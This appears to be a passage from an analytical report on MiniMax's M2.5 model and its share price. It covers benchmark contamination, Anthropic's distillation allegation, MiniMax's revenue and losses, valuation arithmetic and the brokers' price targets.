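| New tasks, February | SWE-rebench | 54.6% | 65.3% | −10.7 |

The SWE-rebench samples are small. The February gap was about six of 57 problems, and a different set of 57 could easily move either model's score by six points. But both models were tested on the same problems, and the gap was similar in two separate months.

M2.5 also did worse against GLM-5 on new tasks than on older public ones. On the older public tasks in SWE-bench Verified, it beat GLM-5, the model from MiniMax's closest stock market rival, by about three points, both in the maintainers' run and in Vals AI's. On new tasks, GLM-5 led by 2.5 points in January and 8.2 in February. Prior exposure to the public tasks could produce this pattern, and so could training that suited M2.5 unusually well to that style of problem.

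Artificial Analysis tested a broader mix of abilities. Its *MiniMax M2.5: Everything You Need to Know* (2026), dated 13 February, called the model "an incremental upgrade". M2.5 scored 42 on the company's Intelligence Index, two points more than M2.1. GLM-5 scored 50 and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 47. Opus 4.6 ranked first on the index at its launch, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. M2.5 improved most clearly in agent work, where its score rose from 47 to 56.

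M2.5 was also less reliable than M2.1 on questions of fact. It answered 25% correctly, up from 22%. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, however, it gave wrong answers to 88% and declined to answer the other 12%. M2.1 gave wrong answers to 67% of such questions. Artificial Analysis subtracts the percentage of all questions answered wrongly from the percentage answered correctly, so M2.5 scored −41 (25 − 66), compared with −30 for M2.1. Users may not notice confident errors in the office and research work that MiniMax was also advertising.

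The Artificial Analysis report and SWE-rebench's January scores both appeared on 13 February, before the Hong Kong market reopened on Monday the 16th. Investors who studied independent tests over the weekend could have read that M2.5 was cheap and better at agent work than its predecessor, but also that it trailed Opus 4.6 by 12 points on new coding tasks and ranked below two Chinese rivals on a general index. If weekend testing explains why the largest gain came in the third session, buyers must have given much more weight to M2.5's low cost and improved agent work than to its rank.

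### Later findings about SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February, a week after the jump, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It had examined 138 tasks that its older model o3 failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that were missing from the problem description. In one case, a correct solution would fail unless the programmer named a new function `get_annotation`.

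OpenAI also checked for contamination, which occurs when a model has been trained on the test problems or their solutions. It used GPT-5 to probe its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Faulty tests and contamination together favour memory over skill, because a model that has memorised the fix can supply a function name that the problem description doesn't mention and a capable programmer would have no reason to choose.

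OpenAI did not test M2.5 or Opus 4.6. Its findings reduce the value of both models' scores, but they do not show that MiniMax gained more from contamination than Anthropic did. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study that had raised similar doubts. In that study, 32.67% of successful fixes were for problems whose report or comments already contained the solution.

*BenchChecker* (2026), published in October, reported that removing contaminated tasks lowered the scores of the ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8% of their value. On tasks of one to four hours, every entry's score fell by more than 20%. Scores fell by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, a related benchmark covering several programming languages. MiniMax's launch scores for M2.5, 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 51.3% on Multi-SWE-bench, were in-house results outside these samples, so the reductions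 can't be applied to them directly.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, as a replacement. The top score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months, and OpenAI then audited that benchmark for faults too.

The tests support a narrower claim than near parity with Opus 4.6. M2.5 came close to Opus 4.6 on a well-known set of public Python problems, and an outside run confirmed that result, but it was clearly behind on new problems of the same general kind. Ke's remark was accurate as worded, because it covered only "several benchmarks". An investor who took it to mean that the two models were about equally useful would have overestimated M2.5.

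### Anthropic's allegation

Developers often make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the technique is common and legitimate. It objected to MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI using fake accounts, because it does not sell access to Claude in China and its terms prohibited this use.

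Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, about four-fifths, to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. It did not say how many of the accounts were MiniMax's. MiniMax's requests concentrated on coding by agents and the use of software tools, M2.5's strongest areas.

Anthropic said it identified MiniMax through request metadata and the infrastructure that sent the requests, and matched their timing to MiniMax's public product plans. It said it detected the activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic also said that when it launched a new Claude model during this period, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. The post does not name the MiniMax model involved. M2.5 is plausible given the date, but M2.1 is also possible because it had come out only in December.

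Anthropic described its evidence but did not publish the underlying records. It also had a stake in the matter, since it competes with MiniMax and used the same post to argue for American limits on chip exports to China. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune*, placed the accusation within a long-running argument over what separates fraud from standard industry practice. Much of that argument concerns how MiniMax got access. Few AI developers could object to distillation itself, since they use it too, but they could object to false accounts and a breach of contract.

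For shareholders, the allegation raised doubts about how MiniMax would keep up. If M2.5's coding ability came partly from Claude's answers, a good score was weaker evidence of MiniMax's own research, and Anthropic could make the company's next model harder to build by blocking its access to Claude. The allegation could also lead to lawsuits or political restrictions. But customers who chose models for price and performance might not care how MiniMax had trained M2.5.

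Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported the allegation at 2 a.m. Hong Kong time on 24 February, so investors had several hours to read it before trading began. MiniMax's shares still rose that morning. Shares in Zhipu, which was not accused, rose more, but they had also fallen further the day before. From the close on 20 February to the morning of the 24th, MiniMax was down 8.6% and Zhipu about 10.5%, so there is no sign in these prices that investors marked MiniMax down for the allegation.

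### From a test score to a share price

Several outside testers found M2.5 capable and much cheaper to use than Opus 4.6, showing that MiniMax has something worth selling. But the company's value depends on how many customers pay, how much revenue remains after computing costs and how long the model's advantage lasts.

Low prices help with the first of these and hurt the second. M2.5 cost about one-ninth as much per task as Opus 4.6, so it would need to complete about nine times as many tasks to bring in the same revenue. Some of those tasks would earn MiniMax nothing, because its published weights allowed companies such as Fireworks and Novita to sell access to the same model. The licence required commercial users to credit MiniMax, which publicises the company but does not produce income by itself.

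M2.5's technical advantage did not last long. By September 2026, Vals AI had tested a DeepSeek model that solved 96.4% of SWE-bench Verified at US$0.10 a task, less than a quarter of the cost it had recorded for M2.5. MiMo V2.5 Pro scored almost the same as M2.5 at US$0.02 a task. As of December 2026, Artificial Analysis marks M2.5 as deprecated, and Vals AI last ranked it 49th of 88 entries. A price of HK$847 a share made sense only if investors expected MiniMax to keep producing competitive models for years and to earn money from them, and they could not test that expectation with benchmark scores from February.

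## Revenue, usage and what the share price implied

When MiniMax's shares jumped on 16 February 2026, the company's latest published accounts ran only to 30 September 2025, four and a half months before it released M2.5. It published its 2025 results on 2 March. The first accounts covering a period when M2.5 was on sale came out on 26 August.

The first column of the table comes from the listing document that MiniMax published in December 2025. The others come from the company's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* and *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. The periods differ in length, so the percentages are easier to compare than the amounts.

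| US$ million | Nine months to September 2025 | Full year 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 53.4 | 79.0 | 116.6 |
| Consumer apps | 38.0 (71%) | 53.1 (67%) | 42.6 (37%) |
| Open Platform and other business services | 15.4 (29%) | 26.0 (33%) | 73.9 (63%) |
| Revenue from outside mainland China | 73% | 73% | 61% |
| Gross profit | 12.5 | 20.1 | 20.8 |
| Gross profit as a share of revenue | 23.3% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
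| Research and development | 180.3 | 252.8 | 296.9 |
| Reported loss | 512.0 | 1,871.6 | 358.0 |
| Adjusted loss | 186.3 | 250.9 | 293.0 |

### What buyers could know on 16 February

MiniMax's revenue grew from US$3.5 million in 2023 to US$30.5 million in 2024. In the first nine months of 2025, it was 2.7 times what it had been in the same period of 2024.

Little of this money came from the kind of work M2.5 does. The character chat apps Talkie and Xingye brought in US$18.8 million over the nine months, of which US$11.2 million came from advertising. The video app Hailuo AI brought in US$17.5 million, and MiniMax's agent app US$0.8 million. The agent app, the Open Platform and other business services together made up 30% of revenue, some of which came from video and speech models.

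About 132,000 users had sent requests to the Open Platform's models at some point, but only about 2,500 had used at least US$50 worth of the service during the nine months. This left a lot of room for growth if M2.5 persuaded developers to pay, but investors had little evidence of how many would.

For each dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax made about 23 cents of gross profit and spent US$3.37 on research and development. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service. More than 90% of that cost was inference, the computing needed to run MiniMax's models for users. Gross profit excludes the cost of training models, which MiniMax counts as research and development.

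MiniMax expected to use about US$27.9 million of cash a month in 2025. It had roughly US$1.05 billion available, enough for about three years at that rate even without the money from its IPO. In its listing document, the company also warned that its 2025 loss would be much larger than its 2024 loss.

### The 2025 results and the US$1.87 billion loss

MiniMax's revenue rose 159% in 2025 to US$79.0 million. This beat analysts' average forecast of US$71.4 million, according to Jiemian's *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO*.

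Revenue growth slowed just before M2.5, according to single-quarter figures calculated by subtracting one set of accounts from another. Revenue rose 11%, from about US$23.0 million in the third quarter of 2025 to US$25.6 million in the fourth. Consumer app revenue fell by about 10%, while Open Platform and business revenue rose by about 70%, to US$10.5 million. Business demand was therefore already growing quickly before M2.5, in a quarter when MiniMax released its M2 and M2.1 models. Buyers on 16 February could not have made this calculation, because MiniMax had not yet published the fourth-quarter figures.

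The reported loss of US$1.87 billion was almost 24 times revenue, but US$1.59 billion of it, or 85%, was an accounting charge that used no cash. Before the IPO, MiniMax's investors held convertible redeemable preferred shares, which would become ordinary shares when the company listed. Because the preferred shares were redeemable, MiniMax recorded them as debt and had to restate that debt at its estimated market value in each set of accounts. As the company became more valuable, the debt grew, and MiniMax recorded the increase as a loss.

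About US$1.28 billion of the charge arose in the last three months of 2025, as the listing approached. A large part of the loss therefore reflected MiniMax's rising valuation. The preferred shares became ordinary shares on 9 January, which removed the debt from the accounts.

MiniMax's adjusted loss of US$250.9 million gives a better idea of what the business was losing. It excludes the charge, as well as US$6.9 million in listing costs and US$24.0 million in share-based pay. Share-based pay uses no cash but dilutes existing shareholders' stakes, and including it would raise the loss to about US$275 million. Other income of US$40.4 million, mainly investment and exchange-rate gains unrelated to selling AI, also reduced the adjusted loss.

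The shares rose by as much as 21% on the morning after the results and closed 9.1% higher at HK$821, according to *MiniMax’s Stock Jumps After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles* (Liu, 2026). That was still below the HK$847 close on 16 February, so investors had already priced in news at least this good by then.

### Usage after M2.5

The March announcement included the company's first figures on demand after the launch. Customers' average daily token use on the M2 series of text models was more than six times as high in February as in December. Use through the Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers, had grown more than tenfold.

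These figures cover the whole M2 series, and M2.5 was available for only the last 17 days of February, so some of the growth probably came from M2.1. The token counts also include free use, such as through OpenHands' temporary offer. Coding Plan subscribers pay a fixed fee, so they can use ten times as many tokens without paying more, as long as they stay within their plan's limits.

Revenue rose much less than usage. MiniMax's managers said on the March earnings call that annual recurring revenue (ARR) had passed US$150 million in February, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax’s ARR tops USD 150 million*. ARR is normally the latest month's revenue from subscriptions and regular use, multiplied by 12. Sacra, which estimates company revenues, puts ARR at US$100 million at the end of 2025 in its profile *MiniMax*, close to four times the fourth quarter's actual revenue.

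ARR rose by about half while token use grew sixfold. ARR also includes the consumer apps, which could hide faster growth in revenue from developers. But even if the whole US$50 million increase came from the Open Platform and business services, which had been earning about US$42 million a year, their revenue would have only slightly more than doubled. Much of the extra use seems to have been free, discounted or covered by subscriptions.

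Free use adds nothing to ARR, and discounts reduce it. A promotion can still inflate it, because multiplying one month's revenue by 12 assumes that customers who came for the offer will stay for a year. Developers who pay by the token can switch to another model at any time, so their spending is less predictable than "recurring" suggests. Yicai's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026) cautioned that ARR is a projection and should not be confused with reported revenue.

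MiniMax also said that M2.5 quickly reached the top of the rankings on OpenRouter, a model marketplace. These rankings were public, unlike the company's own figures, so investors could have followed M2.5's progress over the weekend before the shares jumped.

OpenRouter ranks models by tokens, which favours cheap models and those that need more tokens to finish a task. M2.5 was cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6 and needed more tokens, so for the same number of tasks it would rank well above Opus 4.6 while earning far less. The ranking can also count requests served by other companies that run M2.5, which may earn MiniMax nothing.

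OpenRouter carries only a small part of the world's AI use. In late 2025, M2 became the first Chinese model to exceed 50 billion tokens a day there. *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (Gordon, 2026) reports that China alone was processing 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026. M2.5's ranking was good evidence that programmers wanted to try it at its low price, but it was little help in predicting MiniMax's future income.

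### The price-to-sales ratio

MiniMax had too little revenue and too large a loss for the usual comparison of a share price with profits. Investors can use the price-to-sales ratio instead, which divides a company's market value by its annual revenue. MiniMax had about 313.6 million shares in the first half of 2026. At the closing price on 16 February and an exchange rate of HK$7.82 to the US dollar, its market value was:

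**HK$847 × 313.6 million = HK$266 billion, or US$34.0 billion**

Using the 305 million shares implied by reports on the first day of trading would lower the ratio by less than 3%. The choice of revenue measure affects it far more.

| Measure of MiniMax's revenue | US$ million | Market value divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months to September 2025 | 64.5 | 527 |
| Analysts' average forecast for 2025 | 71.4 | 476 |
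| Actual 2025 revenue | 79.0 | 430 |
| ARR in February 2026 | over 150 | under 227 |

Only the first two measures were available before March. ARR is the fairest measure for a company growing this quickly, and it still gives a ratio above 200 unless the true ARR was well over US$150 million. MiniMax's cash makes little difference to the ratio, because its year-end funds and IPO proceeds came to about US$1.7 billion, or 5% of its market value.

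Anthropic raised US$30 billion in the same month, at a valuation that Gordon gives as US$380 billion. It said when it announced the funding that its revenue was running at US$14 billion a year, which gives a ratio of about 27, compared with 227 for MiniMax. Investors were therefore paying roughly eight times as much for each dollar of MiniMax's annualised revenue as for each dollar of Anthropic's.

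The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic's valuation came from a private negotiation and MiniMax's from daily trading in a small number of shares. Faster expected growth can also justify a higher ratio for a smaller company, but Anthropic was growing very quickly too and had the stronger coding model.

### What would have justified HK$847

Suppose that an investor bought at HK$847 and wanted a return of 15% a year for five years. The revenue that MiniMax would need in 2030 is:

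**S = V × (1 + r)ⁿ ÷ (m × k)**

Here V is the market value at purchase, r is the annual return and n is the number of years. The profit margin, m, is the share of revenue left after all costs, and k is the number of times annual profit that investors would then pay for the company. A margin of 20% and a price of 25 times profit would suit a successful, mature software business. With values in billions of US dollars:

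**34.0 × 1.15⁵ ÷ (0.20 × 25) = 13.7**

MiniMax would need revenue of US$13.7 billion in 2030, or 173 times its 2025 revenue. At a steady rate, that means growing about 180% a year for five years. It would also have to turn a large loss into an annual profit of US$2.7 billion. The calculation assumes that MiniMax issues no more shares, although a company with losses this large usually has to.

The scenario also requires MiniMax to take business from competitors. Its listing document quoted a forecast that the global foundation model market would grow from US$10.7 billion in 2024 to US$206.5 billion in 2029. If MiniMax kept its 0.3% share, its 2029 revenue would be about US$620 million. The scenario requires US$4.9 billion that year, which would take a share about eight times as large.

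Analysts expected very fast growth, but less than the share price implied. JPMorgan forecast that revenue could grow by as much as 138% a year from 2026 to 2030 and that MiniMax would break even by 2029, according to Tiger Brokers' *JPMorgan Initiates MiniMax with Overweight Rating*. Futu's *China's AI battle* dates JPMorgan's report to 9 February, so buyers could have seen it before the jump. Growth at that rate from 2025 would bring revenue to about US$6.0 billion in 2030. Jain (2026), writing for S&P Global in April, gave an average forecast of US$5.8 billion for that year.

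With revenue of US$5.8 billion and the scenario's other assumptions, MiniMax would be worth US$29 billion in early 2031, less than its market value on 16 February 2026. A buyer would earn the 15% return only if the profit margin were 47% or investors paid 59 times profit. Investors might well pay that multiple if revenue were still more than doubling each year in 2030, as these forecasts implied, but the profit margin would also have to reach 20% within about a year of the company breaking even.

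At Friday's close of HK$680, the scenario's assumptions require 2030 revenue of US$11.0 billion, or growth of about 168% a year. An investor who raised that growth forecast to 180% after trying M2.5 could justify Monday's 25% higher price, although no one could forecast five years of growth that precisely.

The share price could also have risen this much without any change in expected revenue. A buyer who kept Friday's forecast but accepted a return of 10% a year instead of 15% would have paid about 25% more for the shares. The rise is therefore consistent with a better opinion of M2.5 or just a greater willingness to take risk.

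### How 2026 compared with the scenario

To grow at a steady 180% a year, MiniMax would need revenue of about US$221 million in 2026. Its first-half revenue was US$116.6 million, almost four times as much as a year earlier. Second-quarter revenue was 81.8% higher than the first quarter's, according to Caijing's *MiniMax 8 月 ARR 超 8 亿美元，B 端收入占比已升至 80%* (2026), which implies about US$41 million in the first quarter and US$75 million in the second. Two more quarters at the second quarter's level would bring the year's total to about US$267 million, so revenue was ahead of the 180% scenario.

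The Open Platform and business services produced three-quarters of the increase in revenue over the first half of 2025. MiniMax attributed their growth to more paying customers, greater use of its models and a subscription called the Token Plan. This growth supports the view of buyers who expected its text models to become a much larger business. M2.5 explains only part of it, since MiniMax had also released a successor, M3, by the end of June.

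By August ARR had passed US$800 million, about 80% of it from businesses and developers. Figures from the spring give some reason for caution about that number. Sacra puts ARR at US$400 million by April, which would produce US$100 million in a quarter, but the accounts imply second-quarter revenue of only about US$75 million. Advance payments explain only a little of the gap, because the amount customers had paid for services not yet delivered rose by just US$10.7 million over the half-year.

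Profitability was much further from the scenario. MiniMax's gross margin, meaning gross profit as a share of revenue, was 17.9%. The accounts imply a margin of about 34% for the second half of 2025, so it had nearly halved in six months. Over that time, revenue rose by US$68 million but gross profit rose by only US$4.4 million. MiniMax instead pointed out that the margin had improved from 12.1% in the first half of 2025.

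A company with a gross margin of 18% can't earn a profit margin of 20%, however much it sells. MiniMax would first have to cut the cost of running its models or charge more for them. Yicai reported that Yan Junjie, the chief executive, said the planned M3.1 model should cost about a third as much to run as M3 did at launch. He intended to pass savings on to customers to attract more use, but still expected the gross margin to improve.

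The reported loss fell by 11% from a year earlier, to US$358.0 million, but only because the charge on preferred shares had almost disappeared. The adjusted loss more than doubled, from US$138.7 million to US$293.0 million. MiniMax spent more on research and development in six months than in all of 2025.

Excluding the IPO proceeds and new bank loans, MiniMax's funds fell by about US$500 million in the half-year, or roughly US$84 million a month, three times the monthly rate it had expected for 2025. About half went into prepayments and similar assets. Spending on these may not continue at that level, but the company still raised more money in July.

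On the day after the interim results, the shares traded at HK$314, according to Yicai's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss, Grows Revenue* (2026). With 349.2 million shares then in issue, MiniMax was worth about US$14.0 billion, or 17 times its August ARR. At the 7 December price of HK$175.2, the same calculation gives about 10 times ARR, down from as much as 227 times in February. The share price fell by 79% between February and 7 December, while ARR had grown more than fivefold by August. The shares therefore fell because investors paid far less for each dollar of MiniMax's revenue, not because sales were slow.

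## The reasons investors and analysts gave at the time

Fund managers, strategists and brokers who commented on MiniMax in January and February 2026 mostly gave the same few reasons for the rise in its shares. They said that Chinese models were improving and that hardly any companies that build language models had listed on a stock exchange. They also said that American rivals had little access to China, that private investors were paying very high prices for OpenAI and Anthropic, and that DeepSeek seemed about to release a new model. Most of these comments were about MiniMax and Zhipu together, and some fit Zhipu better.

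### The case for buying

Ke Yan's comparison of M2.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 was the most specific reason anyone gave for the rise on 16 February. Others spoke of Chinese models in general. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies wrote in a note dated 13 February that new models and large fundraisings had driven a "re-rating" of the sector, meaning that investors would now pay more for the same expected sales. They cited Zhipu's GLM-5, which had taken first place among open models in Artificial Analysis's ranking, according to a Bloomberg article in the Taipei Times.

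UBS analysts Xiong, Fong and Chen (2026) reported in *MiniMax Group* that M2.5 ranked 12th among all text models and fourth among open ones on 16 February, according to Artificial Analysis. Its predecessor, M2, had ranked fifth overall and first among open models in November 2025. MiniMax's models had improved over those three months, but some competitors had overtaken it.

The earliest and most common reason given was the shortage of similar shares. An executive at Fosun Asset Management cited it in January, according to Caixin's *Chinese AI Startups Extend Post-Listing Rally in Hong Kong* (2026). In *China shows the way for LLM listings*, written for the Swiss asset manager Pictet, Schwyn (2026) took the roughly 420,000 retail investors who applied for MiniMax's IPO as a sign of the same scarcity.

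Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, said limited foreign access to the Chinese market gave local developers "a clear run". This is a weak reason to buy MiniMax, because the company earned 73% of its revenue outside mainland China. Morgan Stanley recommended the shares partly because of that foreign revenue, arguing that it meant MiniMax should be valued like international AI companies rather than Chinese software firms, according to Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley evaluates MiniMax as "a globally top-tier foundational model scarce asset"* (2026).

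Investors could compare MiniMax with private AI companies that had much higher valuations. Anthropic had just raised money at US$380 billion, and OpenAI was close to a deal that could value it at more than US$850 billion. MiniMax's US$34 billion could look small beside those figures, though the gap in revenue was proportionally much larger. DeepSeek's expected release added to the excitement, and some investors thought the low cost of Chinese models would speed up their adoption.

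Scarcity and the closed home market had not changed between Friday's close and Monday's, so neither alone can explain why the shares rose 25% in one session. They may explain why the price was already high and why buyers responding to M2.5 pushed it up so much.

### The contrast with the United States

American investors sold shares in software firms and wealth managers because they feared that AI would undermine those businesses, a sell-off Bloomberg called the "AI scare trade". In China, investors looked for companies that would gain from AI, either by selling it or by using it to cut costs. Charu Chanana, chief investment strategist at Saxo Markets, said Americans were anxious about competition for "rich profit pools", while in China the focus was still on getting more people to use AI.

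The difference also depended on which shares people could buy. OpenAI and Anthropic were private, so American investors who expected them to take business from software companies could sell software shares but could not buy shares in either company on an exchange. Investors in Hong Kong could buy MiniMax and Zhipu, and they also bought newly listed chip designers. Biren had risen more than 80% since its listing on 2 January, and Montage Technology more than 98% since 9 February.

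Bloomberg reported a concern that Chinese investors were overlooking the harm AI could do to other companies' profits. If so, that oversight partly explains their optimism.

### The move out of Alibaba and Tencent

When Hong Kong's stock market reopened on 20 February, Alibaba and Tencent fell while the two young developers rose. Billy Leung, an investment strategist at Global X Management, said that "money is rotating into pure AI names" and that holders of the larger companies were taking profits (quoted in Cha, *Chinese AI start-ups surge after holiday in rotation from Big Tech*).

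Alibaba and Tencent had both reported strong use of their AI apps over the holiday. Alibaba's Qwen app had handled 130 million orders, and Tencent's Yuanbao had passed 50 million daily users. But this growth was expensive. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan would together offer about US$870 million in consumer incentives, and Tencent planned to spend US$145 million. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, said investors were asking how soon AI would add to these companies' earnings, while their main businesses were growing more slowly than expected.

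Cha also reports that Chinese regulators had summoned Alibaba, Tencent and others the week before and told them to rein in their promotions. That could have lowered their share prices even if nobody had wanted to buy MiniMax. The price changes fit Leung's account, but they can't show that the same investors sold Alibaba and bought MiniMax.

### Explanations that came after the rise

Most of these comments came after the gains they explained. Bloomberg's *MiniMax shares surge 25% in HK as optimism over Chinese AI firms* (2026), which quoted Ke, gave the closing price, so it appeared after trading ended. The article with the American comparison gave MiniMax's gain since listing as 488%, which matches the close on 20 February.

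People asked why a share has risen usually give reasons for it to rise. The answers Bloomberg published show which ideas were circulating among professionals, but its articles don't say whether any of the people quoted had bought MiniMax shares. Several of them mentioned interest from retail investors, but the articles hardly quote any retail investors.

JPMorgan's first report on MiniMax is better evidence of cause because it came before a price move. On 10 February, MiniMax rose by as much as 11% and Zhipu by 24% after the bank recommended both stocks, according to Stock News' *JPMorgan Champions AI Leaders*. Neither GLM-5 nor M2.5 had been released yet. The recommendation probably moved the shares that day, but MiniMax closed at about HK$513 on 11 February and climbed to HK$847 afterwards.

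### What brokers thought the shares were worth

Citic Securities valued MiniMax at about HK$53 billion in a report dated 8 January, the day before trading began. That is roughly HK$170 a share, barely above the offer price. By the second day of trading, the company's market value had passed HK$120 billion, according to Caixin.

Tiger Brokers reported JPMorgan's target price, Deep News reported Guotai Haitong's, and Stock News reported CICC's in *CICC Initiates Coverage on MINIMAX-WP with "Outperform" Rating and HK$1109 Target Price*. Wallstreetcn reported Goldman Sachs's in *Goldman Sachs initiates coverage on MiniMax* (2026).

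| Date in 2026 | Broker | Rating | Valuation or target (HK$ a share) | Price at the time (HK$) | Passed by the close on 16 February? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Citic Securities | – | about 170 | 165 (offer price) | Yes, on 9 January |
| 9 February | JPMorgan | Overweight | 700 | about 515 | Yes, on 16 February |
| 16 February | Guotai Haitong | Add | 620 | 680 | Yes, by 13 February |
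| By 20 February | Morgan Stanley | Overweight | 930 | 847 | No, but passed on 20 February |
| 20 February | UBS | Buy | 1,000 | 847 | No |
| 20 February | CICC | Outperform | 1,109 | 847 | No |
| 23 February | Goldman Sachs | Neutral | 1,018 | 970 | No |

MiniMax's shares therefore closed on Monday above all three price targets published by 16 February. Guotai Haitong's target was already below the share price on the day it was published, probably because the shares had risen while the firm was preparing its report.

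The later targets were all above the share price, and they were close together even though the forecasts behind them differed widely. Goldman Sachs expected revenue of US$980 million in 2027, 40% more than Morgan Stanley's US$700 million, but its target was only 9% higher. Analysts had considerable freedom to choose a valuation that put their targets near the current price.

### How UBS reached HK$1,000

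Xiong, Fong and Chen forecast that MiniMax's ARR would reach US$318.1 million in December 2026. They multiplied this by 125, converted it to Hong Kong dollars and divided by the number of shares:

**US$318.1 million × 125 × 7.9 ÷ 314 million = HK$1,000**

At HK$847, the shares already traded at about 107 times the ARR forecast that UBS used. The 18% gain UBS predicted therefore came entirely from applying a multiple of 125 instead. UBS put the average multiple for companies that build AI applications at about 50, which would have given a target of HK$400.

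UBS argued that model developers deserve higher valuations because their potential revenue is larger, and noted that investors had valued Elon Musk's xAI at about US$230 billion on very little revenue. It also cited Zhipu's strong share price and the scarcity of similar listed companies. This part of the argument is circular, since it uses investors' enthusiasm for such shares as evidence that they are worth more.

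As a check, UBS valued each of MiniMax's businesses separately and arrived at US$40.6 billion, or HK$1,025 a share. It valued the service that sells access to MiniMax's models at 5% of Anthropic's valuation, or US$19 billion, nearly half the total. Under this method, every US$100 billion that private investors add to Anthropic's valuation adds about HK$126 to the value of a MiniMax share.

UBS based the 5% on OpenRouter, where customers used over a third as many MiniMax tokens as Anthropic tokens, at about a tenth of the price. Multiplying those figures gives a little over 3%. But UBS expected this part of MiniMax to bring in only US$79 million of revenue in 2026, or 0.4% of the US$18 billion that Anthropic had forecast for itself. At 0.4% of Anthropic's valuation, the business would have been worth about US$1.7 billion, so UBS was assuming that MiniMax would catch up a long way with Anthropic.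 UBS also acknowledged that much of the recent growth on OpenRouter came from OpenClaw, a fashionable agent program that could run on MiniMax's older M2.1 model, and that OpenClaw's popularity might not last.

The report included a downside case of HK$320, 68% below the main target, based on 2026 revenue of US$175 million, 16% below the main forecast of US$209 million. The share price was cut by more than revenue because UBS assumed that investors would also pay a much lower multiple. Morgan Stanley's pessimistic case was HK$300 and Goldman Sachs's was HK$380.

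MiniMax's sales far exceeded what these cases assumed. Its ARR passed US$800 million in August, more than twice what UBS had expected by December. Yet the shares were at HK$175.2 on 7 December, below all three pessimistic values. UBS had overestimated profitability, expecting a gross margin of about 32% in 2026, while MiniMax reported 17.9% for the first half. But its largest error was overestimating how much investors would pay for each dollar of revenue.

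### The doubts

Vey-Sern Ling, a managing director at the Swiss private bank Union Bancaire Privée, attributed much of the demand to retail investors who wanted shares in the first Chinese developers to list. He warned that both companies were at an early stage, with "significant uncertainty around adoption and monetization". Bloomberg published his remarks on Friday 13 February, before the shares jumped on Monday.

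Ling questioned whether customers would use the models and whether those who did would pay enough. MiniMax later reported rapid growth in both token use and revenue, which largely resolved the first doubt. The second proved more serious because the gross margin fell as sales rose.

In the same article, Bloomberg cautioned that the shares might be rising too fast. Zhipu's shares were already above JPMorgan's year-end target of HK$400, and Bloomberg said thinner trading than in large technology companies might be exaggerating price swings. Other market watchers told Bloomberg that higher valuations would be hard to sustain if earnings did not keep up.

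Some brokers that recommended the shares also raised doubts. JPMorgan named MiniMax and Zhipu as top picks but predicted in its sector report that companies controlling distribution, such as Tencent and Alibaba, would earn the largest profits, according to Futu. Its analysts could hold both views if they thought a small developer's shares had more room to rise. Still, the prediction is in tension with the argument that investors should move from Alibaba and Tencent to MiniMax.

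### Banks with business ties to MiniMax

Four of the brokers in the table had helped sell MiniMax's shares. CICC and UBS were sponsors of the IPO, the banks that guide a company through listing and check its documents. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley helped them coordinate the sale, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI firm MiniMax targets up to $539m in Hong Kong IPO*. A copy of the listing document published by saranormous lists expected underwriting costs of HK$133 million, including fees and commissions.

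UBS disclosed the conflict in its February report, stating that it had received investment banking fees from MiniMax in the past year and expected to receive or seek more within three months. In July, UBS and Morgan Stanley managed the sale of HK$9.5 billion of new shares and HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds. MiniMax's *Completion of Placing of 35,600,000 New Class A Shares Under General Mandate* shows commissions and other expenses of about HK$164 million for the two sales together.

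These ties also help explain the timing of the reports. In Hong Kong, a sponsor may not publish research on a company for 40 days after its IPO is priced, according to IFEC, the city's investor education body. MiniMax had expected to set its price by 7 January, which puts the fortieth day on 16 February. UBS and CICC both published on the 20th, the next trading day. The rule had prevented them from publishing much earlier, so the timing of their reports doesn't show that they were responding to M2.5 or to the price jump. Investors who knew the rule could also have bought on the 16th in the hope of favourable reports after the holiday, though there is no direct evidence that anyone did.

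The four banks with ties set higher targets than JPMorgan and Guotai Haitong, which Reuters does not name among the banks leading the IPO. But the four also published later, after the price had risen, so their higher targets alone can't show that fees influenced them. Goldman Sachs gave only a neutral rating, while JPMorgan and Guotai Haitong gave favourable ones. Buy ratings were also common. At the end of 2025, UBS had a buy rating on 52% of the companies it covered and a sell rating on 7%.

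Brokers were slow to lower their targets when the shares fell. On 18 June MiniMax closed at HK$497.60, while the latest UBS target in Stock Analysis' *MiniMax Group Analyst Ratings* (2026) was still HK$1,000. Citic Securities, which had estimated about HK$170 a share in January, had a target of HK$1,300. JPMorgan had by then moved to neutral and cut its target to HK$400, according to Byoviral's *Zhipu Shares Surge 48% After JPMorgan Raises Price Target* (2026). UBS and Morgan Stanley managed the July share sale, which was priced at HK$268. According to Webull, UBS repeated its buy rating on 14 July, the day the sale was completed.

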